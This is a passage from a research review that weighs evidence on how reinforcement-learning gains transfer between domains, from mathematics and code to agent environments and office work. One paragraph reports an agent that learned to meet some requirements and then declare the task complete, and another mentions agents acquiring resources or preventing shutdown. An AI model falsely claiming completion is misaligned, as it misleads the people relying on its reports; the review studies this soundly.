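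On average, Pass@1 rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own training domain, while two coding models from the Absolute Zero Reasoner family gained 30 and 25 points. Without those two, the average change was a loss of 0.2 points in-domain and 3.7 points out-of-domain. Their gains are also suspiciously large. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, the 7B model solved 0.5% of the problems before training and 76.8% after. A base model built for programming can almost certainly write simple Python, so most of that rise probably comes from presenting the code in a usable form.

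The same model's results show how the averaging can mislead. Outside programming, the model improved on six of nine tests, including a rise from 11.4 to 80.1 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Yet its average out-of-domain score fell by 23.3 points. Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of questions. LegalBench, where the model fell from 61.7 to 17.5, must carry more than 40% of the weight to produce that loss, so the drop partly reflects poor results on legal questions.

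### Structured and unstructured reasoning

To isolate the effect of the training domain, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO. They trained each copy for a single pass over 40,000 problems from one domain, either mathematics, programming or other subjects that depend on knowledge. The table leaves out three programming tests on which every copy scored below 6%.

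| Group | Test | Base | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| | MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| | AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| | AMC 2023 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| Programming | HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| | MBPP | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| | BigCodeBench | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
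| | LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| Knowledge | PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| | MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| | TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| | LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| | FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how structured the reasoning is. Mathematics and code are structured, because a solution follows definite logical steps in a precise notation. Legal, medical and financial questions are unstructured. The solver has no fixed sequence of operations to follow and has to interpret documents, weigh conflicting evidence and cope with missing information. On this account, gains transfer between structured domains but not from structured to unstructured ones. Training on unstructured material can help with mathematics, because flexible reasoning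 includes structured reasoning.

They tested the distinction by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test problems and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in two domains, using the Jeffreys divergence:

*J* = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of a given kind of step in the two domains, and the sum runs over all kinds. *J* is zero when the shares match. *J* was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge.

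These distances are consistent with mathematics and code being similar, but they cannot explain why transfer would work in only one direction, since *J* is the same whichever domain comes first. They also don't predict the results in the table. Code is much further from the knowledge tasks than mathematics is, yet training on code lowered the FinBench score less and raised the PubMedQA score more than training on mathematics did.

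The evidence for the asymmetry is thin. After training on knowledge, all four mathematics scores rose, but three rose by one point or less. Hu and colleagues also report that published models trained on unstructured material gained an average of 21.4 points in mathematics, but the models' individual scores give this little support. Both finance models got worse at mathematics overall. The one large gain came from an NVIDIA model listed as trained on following instructions, which went from 2.9 to 56.2 on AIME. This gain is measured against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it also includes the effect of any other training NVIDIA gave the model.

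A more serious problem is that training on knowledge did not improve scores on the knowledge tests. The model's reward had risen 71% by the end of training, but its score fell by 10.6 points on FinBench and 4.0 on MedQA. Mathematics training lowered both scores by less. If training on unstructured questions does not raise these scores, the fact that mathematics training does not raise them either is weak evidence about the difference between structured and unstructured reasoning. Scores on these tests may be hard to raise with this kind of training in so small a model.

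Training on code did not improve mathematics either, whereas in the six-domain study each helped the other. Training on mathematics did improve programming, by about three to four points on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. *Breaking Barriers* (ICLR 2026) states in its abstract that gains "generalize inconsistently", which fits these scores better than a rule about structure does.

### Transfer from bug fixes, puzzles and games

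Three other experiments report gains in domains that seem very different from the training task. In each, mathematics is a main target.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the recorded history of open-source software. Given a bug report and the complete text of the relevant files, the model had to write an edit that would fix the bug. The reward was −1 for an answer in the wrong format and otherwise ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the edit matched the text of the developers' fix. Training did not involve running the code, and the model answered in a single response instead of working as an agent. After 1,600 training steps, the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified within a fixed procedure that generated and compared many candidate fixes.

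The trained model also improved on tasks other than bug fixing. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding short programs, its scores rose from 60.5 to 71.6 for finding inputs and from 61.9 to 75.5 for predicting outputs. Its MATH score rose from 63.2 to 73.7. However, the original model scores 70.9 when the scoring also accepts answers in another common format, so the improvement in mathematics is closer to 3 points than to 10. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and did not change on two tests of programming with software libraries.

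Wei and colleagues also trained the model by SFT on solutions to the same kind of problem, mixed with general data. SFT matched reinforcement learning on predicting outputs (75.1) but lowered most of the other scores. The CRUXEval results complicate the six-domain map, which classifies such tasks as simulation, a domain that supposedly needs its own training. Bug fixing may be similar enough to these tasks to serve as practice for them. The map's only simulation test was also much harder than CRUXEval, which could explain the difference.

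In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles with three to seven characters, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, if Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave, then Zoey must be a knave and Oliver a knight. A program can generate unlimited puzzles of this kind along with their answers. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a strict format. Its average score on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and it solved 67% of puzzles with eight characters, although it had trained on none that large.

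The model also improved by 125% on AIME exams from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on the easier AMC exams. Both figures are relative gains, so a low starting score may account for the larger AIME figure. The later six-domain study found that training in other domains improved AMC scores more readily than AIME scores. Transfer need not run both ways, so training on puzzles can help with mathematics even if training on mathematics doesn't help with puzzles. Xie and colleagues warn that because they used a small set of puzzles, transfer to real mathematical and programming work remains untested.

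In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on games instead of written problems. The model played noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a trading game against a copy of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely. Because both players share the same weights, the opponent improves as the model does.

Self-play requires changing how advantages are usually calculated. In noughts and crosses, for example, the player who moves first wins more often, and training would otherwise attribute the extra wins to better moves. The program therefore subtracts from each result a running average of the reward for that role in that game. Without this step, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves.

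After 400 steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For comparison, they trained the same models by SFT on 25,000 games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played.

| Starting model | Average before | After SFT on games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
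| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added little. Training against random opponents led to collapse, which counts against the idea that any reward would have produced the gains, as random rewards sometimes do for Qwen's mathematics models. Fixed opponents helped only until the model learned to exploit them.

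The gains still include more than skill at games. Imitating the larger model's play produced over half of the improvement in both Qwen models, and some of that could come from copying the larger model's style of reasoning. Against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, the trained 4B model won 59.5% of games on average, compared with 18.7% for the base model. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version won 57.6% without this training, so general tuning can provide much of the increase in win rate that self-play produced.

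### Why the studies disagree

How much a model gains in other domains depends a good deal on the starting model. In *SPIRAL*, the three pretrained models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, the instruction-tuned one 2.0 and the distilled one 1.4. A distilled model has already learned to reason at length, so further training has less to bring out. Hu and colleagues ran their main experiment on a distilled model and found that training on mathematics led to a loss of 1.8 points outside mathematics. When they repeated the training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they found a statistically significant gain of 1.4 points. They count this as further evidence of weak transfer, because the model gained more in mathematics, but the change from a loss to a gain matters for anyone who hopes that skills will stay in the domain where they were trained.

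Much of the Llama gain may again come from a change in how the model answers. Training on mathematics raised its MedQA score from 20.1 to 53.5, which is too large a jump to come from medical knowledge, since the training supplied none. A cleaner test would use a base model that already answers in the right format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes close. It trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested them on GSM8K, where the base model already formatted its answers correctly and scored 83%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 88%, while SFT alone left it at 82%. So there is still some transfer when format isn't the obstacle, but it is modest, and both tasks are mathematical.

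The choice of target domain matters at least as much. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on different prompts and with different kinds of reward. Training on chat prompts, scored by a model that predicts human preferences, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics itself. Gains on open-ended tasks required this preference-based reward and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. If training on chat can improve mathematics this much, the gains from training on poker or logic puzzles are better evidence that mathematics improves easily than that these tasks have much in common with it. The same asymmetry would lead studies that test mainly mathematics to report more transfer than studies that test law and finance.

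Model size explains less, since the six-domain pattern was nearly the same at 7B and 32B, and the 70B model in *SWE-RL* gained only a few points in mathematics once the effect of format was excluded. Length of training has a clearer effect. When Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics, the gain in that domain grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points between steps 100 and 1,200, while the loss in other domains grew from 0.3 to 1.5. A study that stops early, or keeps the checkpoint with the best overall average, will therefore show less forgetting.

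Some apparent disagreements may come from measurement. Hu and colleagues found that training on a mixture of domains lowered mathematics scores by 3.6 points, whereas the six-domain study found almost no interference. Without MATH500, that loss shrinks to about 0.6 points, and the MATH500 scores look unreliable. Two versions of the mathematics run, each after one pass through the data, scored 87.1 and 72.6 on that test.

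The studies also conflict on whether training on code helps mathematics. It did in the six-domain study but not in the three-domain one, and the studies differ in too many ways to show why. Nobody has explained why training on knowledge questions made a model worse at them. The order of training matters too. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that stopped after science, even though both subjects are well covered in pretraining and each improved the other in the six-domain study.

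## Transfer between simulated environments for agents

An agent may act dozens of times in one task. It can therefore fail in ways that never appear in a single written answer, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating an action that has already failed, but it also has chances to recover from a poor choice. Training that improves written answers may therefore do little to improve an agent's actions, and skill at acting may transfer differently from skill at answering.

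*CARL* (2026), a paper on teaching models to respect constraints, reports an experiment in which a model became much better at writing plans but no better at acting in two simulated environments. Qwen3-8B was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on BlocksWorld, where the model writes a complete plan for rearranging blocks, and its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 73.8%. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores where the agent acts step by step, its success rate fell from 21.9% to 18.8%. Judging by the percentages, that is a loss of four tasks out of 128, which could be chance. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate stayed at 0.8%.

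*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put Qwen3-4B in identical situations before and after reinforcement learning and scored 16 actions from each version. The trained version chose better actions than the untrained one in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version also finished more of the attempts with an inserted mistake (in programming, 38.5% compared with 22.9% for the untrained version). Most of its overall advantage disappeared when few turns were allowed.

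On these tasks, training mainly improved recovery and persistence. Changing course when an action fails is also part of agentic planning, and it could be useful in almost any environment. But Zhu and colleagues measured improvement on the tasks themselves, not transfer.

### One model in four environments

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, the study used Sokoban, a puzzle of pushing a box to a target on a small grid, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. A typical SciWorld task is to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

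The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had no skill there to lose. The experiments therefore used two specially prepared starting models. One had been trained with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on a mix of expert SciWorld sessions and model-generated sessions from ALFWorld and WebShop.

They ran GRPO for 150 steps from each starting point, with three random seeds. The table gives success rates averaged over the last four saved checkpoints, with the training environment in brackets.

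| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-prepared | Before training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | – |
| SFT-prepared | Before training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
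| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Every model improved greatly in its training environment, but 16 of the 18 scores in other environments fell. The other two, both on Sokoban, rose by 1.5 and 0.3 points. Liu, Guan and colleagues had already seen in preliminary experiments that performance in other environments dropped as training went on, so they mainly wanted to find what preserves an agent's skill. When they say an environment generalises well, they usually mean that training there lowered scores elsewhere by less.

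Unfamiliar formatting is unlikely to have caused the losses, because all four environments listed the permitted actions and required the same format, in which the model reasons and then acts.

### Why a box puzzle did less damage than household chores

To compare training environments, the team ranked the resulting models on each held-out environment and added up the ranks. Among the models that had SFT before RL, the one trained on SciWorld ranked best, followed by those trained on Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Two properties seemed to go with a better rank.

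State information richness is how much information the agent must process at each step, and the team measured it as the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions, and they measured it as the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. Both averages come from 128 attempts per environment by the SFT-prepared model. The last column below averages the changes in that model's three held-out scores.

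| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Mean change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

In the study, training on Sokoban left the model better at SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and moving objects in a building. A Sokoban state lists the coordinates of every wall, box and target, and pushing the box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Practising Sokoban may therefore teach an agent to pick out the relevant details and think ahead, which it also needs to do in SciWorld's laboratory. ALFWorld's shorter states demand less of this.

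The scores only modestly support the explanation. SciWorld success fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, compared with 10.0% after training on ALFWorld. It fell least, to 13.8%, after training on WebShop, which has the lowest planning complexity of the four environments.

Training on ALFWorld might also harm performance in other environments more simply because the model learns more there. To check, the team continued the Sokoban run to 300 steps, which raised the model's gain on Sokoban to 68.4 points, compared with the 60.6 it gained in ALFWorld. The Sokoban-trained model still scored well above the ALFWorld-trained model on WebShop (36.9 versus 30.5), but its SciWorld score had dropped to 9.7, so it no longer had an advantage there.

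With only four environments, many other pairs of properties would also fit the ranking. Character count mainly separates ALFWorld from the rest, and step count mainly separates WebShop. Step count also depends heavily on how often the starting model fails. If that model solves 14% of Sokoban puzzles, as in the main results, failures alone account for 43 of the 44 steps. The ranking also depends on the starting model, since ALFWorld and Sokoban tied for first from the RL-prepared start. Liu, Guan and colleagues call this evidence indicative, not conclusive.

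### Irrelevant details, thinking and prior demonstrations

The team then tested the effect of state information directly by adding text irrelevant to the goal in about half of the training attempts, such as an extra cracked bowl in an ALFWorld kitchen, more advertisements on a WebShop page, or rubble beyond the wall in a Sokoban description. The rules and rewards stayed the same.

With the added text, 11 of the 15 held-out scores were higher than after ordinary training. For example, the RL-prepared model trained on Sokoban scored 24.8 on WebShop with the text and 15.0 without it. Only one of the 15 scores was higher than before training, so the text mostly reduced forgetting. The text also varied from one state to the next, and this variety may have helped more than the amount of text. Adding the same sentences every time would help separate these explanations.

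Writing out reasoning before each action made a larger difference in some runs. Without it, the SFT-prepared model trained in ALFWorld succeeded on 1.0% of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5%. When that model trained in the other three environments, its combined held-out success was 22% to 36% lower without written reasoning. The paper reports losses of more than 200%, which are impossible for a success rate and do not follow from its scores. Written reasoning was less useful in the training environment, where three of the seven runs gained more without it.

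One possible reason is that a model that has to explain each action relies less on shortcuts that work in only one environment. But the team removed thinking from both training and testing, so some of the loss may come from testing the model without thinking rather than from what it learned in training.

Prior SFT reduced forgetting in the environments it covered. Training on Sokoban reduced WebShop success by 56% in the RL-prepared model but by only 11% in the SFT-prepared one. The WebShop examples came from a model's own sessions and included failures, so even imperfect examples seem to have helped. Sokoban, which the SFT data did not cover, became more vulnerable to forgetting. After training in WebShop, the RL-prepared model's Sokoban score hardly changed, while the SFT-prepared model's fell from 14.1 to 9.0. Sokoban was the only environment left out, so this is weak evidence that SFT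 generally makes other skills more vulnerable to forgetting.

### New tasks and new environments

Agents handle new tasks in a familiar environment much more easily than they handle unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, an ICML paper. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, ALFWorld and three other environments: SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search tool; TextCraft, where it gathers and crafts items; and BabyAI, where it follows instructions such as going to a red ball.

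The training generalised well within an environment. The 7B model gained an average of 41 points on test tasks from the environment it trained in. The team also sorted tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them, and found that training generalised well across the two levels. Gains in new environments were much smaller, averaging 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B. The table shows the 7B model's scores, again with the training environment in brackets.

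| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | (86.5) | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | (46.1) | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | (80.9) | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | (92.0) | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | (88.8) |

Fifteen of the 20 scores in new environments rose. BabyAI scores improved regardless of which environment the model trained on, and they account for more than half of the total gain. Excluding BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain is about 1.7 points. Transfer to new environments is "unstable", according to the paper's abstract. For example, training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points but lowered the ALFWorld score by 10.

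The WebShop gain seems to come from a fairly specific skill, writing focused search queries. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products. After SearchQA training, it searched for the key details and chose the right item. Recovery from failure did not transfer as readily. In another example, a model trained in ALFWorld failed to find an answer in SearchQA and kept repeating nearly the same search, while the SearchQA-trained model refined its query and recovered.

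Training in BabyAI caused the largest loss, lowering the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. In a Stanford course project, *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?*, Liu and Sjoqvist trained the 3B model in BabyAI with and without this list. Both versions succeeded on 1.3% of ALFWorld tasks, the same rate as the untrained model, and they concluded that the list was not the cause. But a score that starts near zero has little room to fall, and they did not test WebShop, where the large loss occurred.

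### When the signs disagree

Liu, Guan and colleagues found that training in ALFWorld lowered WebShop performance, while Xi and colleagues found that it helped. Results for Sokoban also conflict. According to *GlyphBench* (2026), the *lmgame-Bench* study found that reinforcement learning on Sokoban or Tetris improved WebShop performance.

The Meta team used Llama and Xi's team used Qwen, which may account for some of the difference. The starting point probably matters too, because a model may lose a skill it has only begun to learn much more easily than one it has practised thoroughly. The RL-prepared model had learned most of its WebShop skill in 20 training steps, and the next 150 steps elsewhere more than halved its WebShop score. Xi and colleagues trained their 7B model in one environment until it stopped improving, then moved it to a second. Across 20 such pairs, its score in the first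 environment fell by an average of only 2 points. When WebShop came first, the model's score there stayed above 85 whichever environment came second.

The studies partly agree. In both, WebShop training lowered ALFWorld scores. Xi's results also fit the Meta team's ranking of WebShop above ALFWorld as a training environment, because the WebShop-trained 7B model did better than the ALFWorld-trained one on all three environments that neither had trained in.

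### Same actions, different content

Transfer is stronger when the agent can keep using the same actions. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) generated fictional worlds of people connected by family and friendship, with a simple article about each person. Agents had to search these articles to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Because the worlds were fictional, no fact the agents learned could help in the real world.

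After this training, the researchers tested four small models on questions about real Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a standard test whose questions require several documents, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on the harder FRAMES. Some of the gain may come from learning the search format, which was the same in training and testing. But training on invented facts often led to better results on the newer tests than training on real facts.

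The comparison of question types also bears on planning complexity. Questions with longer chains of relationships produced most of the transfer. Adding constraints, such as an unusual attribute, gave the agent more information to process but made transfer worse, because the agent could find the right article by pasting in the question and never learned to break it into parts.

*Witness* (2026) reports that models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, trained on 22 puzzle games whose rules they had to discover, also improved on games with rules absent from training.

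*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. An agent might use such predictions for planning, although planning involves more than prediction. The model's score improved by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on other software tools. The gains outside terminals appeared within ten training steps, so quickly that the training may have drawn out knowledge the model already had.

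### Small models and toy environments

Controlled experiments are inexpensive with small models and simple simulations. Researchers can train copies of the same model in different environments, repeat each run and attribute the differences to the training. These experiments show that training in one environment can damage an agent's skill in another, and that gains in other environments are usually a small fraction of the gain in the training environment.

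These results are a poor guide to how much transfer to expect from larger models. An 8B model that rarely completes a laboratory task has little skill to build on, and a change of a few points may come from only a handful of tasks. Larger models trained on professional work have shown broader gains, as Mehta and colleagues found with Kimi K2.7 Code on six coding benchmarks. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) attributes transfer partly to realistic training environments, whereas the Meta team found that realism mattered little among its four environments.

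Simple environments also leave most of the safety question untested. A Sokoban agent cannot acquire money or computing power, or prevent anyone from switching it off, so its behaviour can't show whether it has strategic awareness. An agent may also score lower in a new environment and still be able to plan there. After training in ALFWorld, the SFT-prepared model became less successful at WebShop tasks, but it still pursued the goal and completed 30.5% of them, which required searching for products, comparing them and choosing among them over several steps.

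## Transfer between office work, software engineering and other professional tasks

Most of the evidence on transfer from realistic professional work comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-written training tasks to AI developers and so benefits commercially if those tasks teach general skills. Its papers mainly report gains, but some results show no change or a decline. A few other groups have run related experiments.

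### From some coding tasks to others

The nearest transfer is from one kind of programming to another. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. The agent had to change an existing code repository in 1,000 of them and produce a result using terminal commands in the other 700. The reward was the share of hidden checks the result passed, but on repository tasks it was zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. The model made one pass through the tasks, with no SFT beforehand.

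| Test | Harness | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Like training | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | Like training | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Like training | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
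| Terminal-Bench 4 | Like training | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | New | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

SWE-Bench Pro contains software issues that require changes to several files, DeepSWE consists of requests for new features, and the Terminal-Bench tests cover command-line work. In SWE-Marathon, the agent must build complete systems and has up to ten hours for some of them, far longer than anything in the training set.

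All six scores rose, and the pooled improvement is statistically significant, although three of the intervals include zero. Each score after training comes from one run of one trained model, and scores can differ a good deal between runs. Before the extra training, Kimi K2.7 Code scored 31.0% on the public DeepSWE leaderboard but 26.5% when Surge ran it in the same harness.

The evidence for transfer to unfamiliar harnesses is weaker than the size of the gains suggests. The gain on SWE-Marathon is only four tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Surge took the base model's score from an outside evaluator instead of running the model itself, so differences between the two test set-ups could account for some of the gain.

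The base model's failed attempts were often nearly correct. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 listed requirements, it built nearly everything, but it failed 16 of 137 tests because it defined two functions in the wrong place. The trained model passed all 137 tests.

Another task asked for a program to solve a two-dimensional physics problem, without reference answers. The base model wrongly decided that the problem was effectively one-dimensional, then tested its program on data based on the same mistake. The trained model chose a solution first, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check, which exposed a fault before it submitted the work. The training set contained no such physics problems, but it included many tasks with a precise specification, a hidden test and no answer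 to compare with.

### Skills and behaviours

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), a team from Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University with no link to Surge, propose an explanation for this kind of transfer in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. They distinguish skills from behaviours. A skill is the ability to take a single step correctly, such as writing a valid search command. A behaviour is a pattern across steps, such as inspecting files before changing them or abandoning an approach that keeps failing.

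The "agentic compositional generalization" hypothesis is that pretraining and SFT supply skills, while reinforcement learning mainly shapes the behaviours that select and combine them. If so, an agent entering a new domain would need the skills for that domain but could reuse the behaviours it learned in another.

To test this, they sorted terminal tasks into eight domains. They started with a Qwen3-8B model already trained to imitate a broad collection of terminal sessions, and ran reinforcement learning on tasks from all eight domains or from fewer. The smallest run used about 800 tasks from two domains, debugging and systems. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved.

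| Test domain | Before RL | After RL on two domains | After RL on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (in both runs) | 43.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Systems (in both runs) | 26.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Build | 34.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| Graph | 28.1 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Numerical | 45.5 | 57.6 | 69.7 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| All tasks | 32.3 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

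After training on two domains, the model gained an average of about 17 points in the six other domains and 14 in those two. Results for individual domains are unreliable, since the graph and security domains appear, from their percentages, to have only 32 tasks each. The domains also differ mainly in subject, because every task takes place in the same terminal and comes from the same synthetic collection.

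Yao and colleagues also found that the skills a model starts with affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of the model on equally large collections of sessions, one narrow and one diverse. The copies scored about the same after fine-tuning, but the copy trained on diverse sessions was clearly ahead after reinforcement learning.

They then tried to predict from the record of an attempt whether it had succeeded. A classifier given only behaviours, such as how often the agent repeated itself, ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74% of the time. A classifier given mainly the skills that appeared did so about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to skills, because the record showed only that a skill appeared, not whether the agent used it correctly. Behaviours can also be symptoms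 of missing skills, since an agent that is stuck because it lacks a skill will probably repeat itself.

A better test is to reward a behaviour directly and see whether performance improves. When the team penalised repetition, the agent repeated itself less and did better on average across four benchmarks. Rewarding it for verifying its work before finishing made it verify more often but did not improve its performance. More frequent checking is evidently not enough, which fits the Kimi experiment, where both versions of the model tested their work often but the trained one chose better tests.

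Training can also teach a bad habit. In an early experiment, the team used unfiltered tasks and gave credit for partial success. The agent, which started from the model with the narrow background, learned to meet some of the requirements and then declare the task complete. Its scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on outside benchmarks.

### From office work to software

The most distant transfer in these studies is from office work to programming. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describe the same training run. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and file management, none of which was software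 engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool use.

The base model almost never completed these tasks, so training began with SFT on 3,000 successful sessions from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. Reinforcement learning then used the same 363 tasks, with eight attempts at each task and a reward based on the share of the grader's criteria that each attempt met.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
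|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work, as in training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The SWE-Bench Pro gain is about 42 tasks out of 731. That is roughly 2.6 standard errors even if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain it. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks. Surge trained the model once, and a second training run might give a larger or smaller transfer. Further passes over the same tasks did not help, and performance had fallen by the third pass.

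Training may also have caused losses that the average doesn't show. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the trained model solved and the base model did not. If that count and the scores come from the same runs, the net gain of 42 means the trained model failed about 35 tasks that the base model had solved. They may come from different runs, because the paper also lists 12 newly solved tasks in the held-out office set, where the trained model's score of 27.5% means it solved only 11 in total.

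This result is evidence against narrow competence, since a developer who wanted only a better office assistant would also have got a better programmer. It is weaker evidence about confined planning, because the base model could already work as a software agent. The training therefore improved planning in a domain where the model already planned.

### One habit in two domains

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the transfer to four working habits: choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of relevant information, keeping to the overall requirements while fixing a local problem, and checking that the work is done. They illustrate each habit with one case from general office or tool work and one from software.

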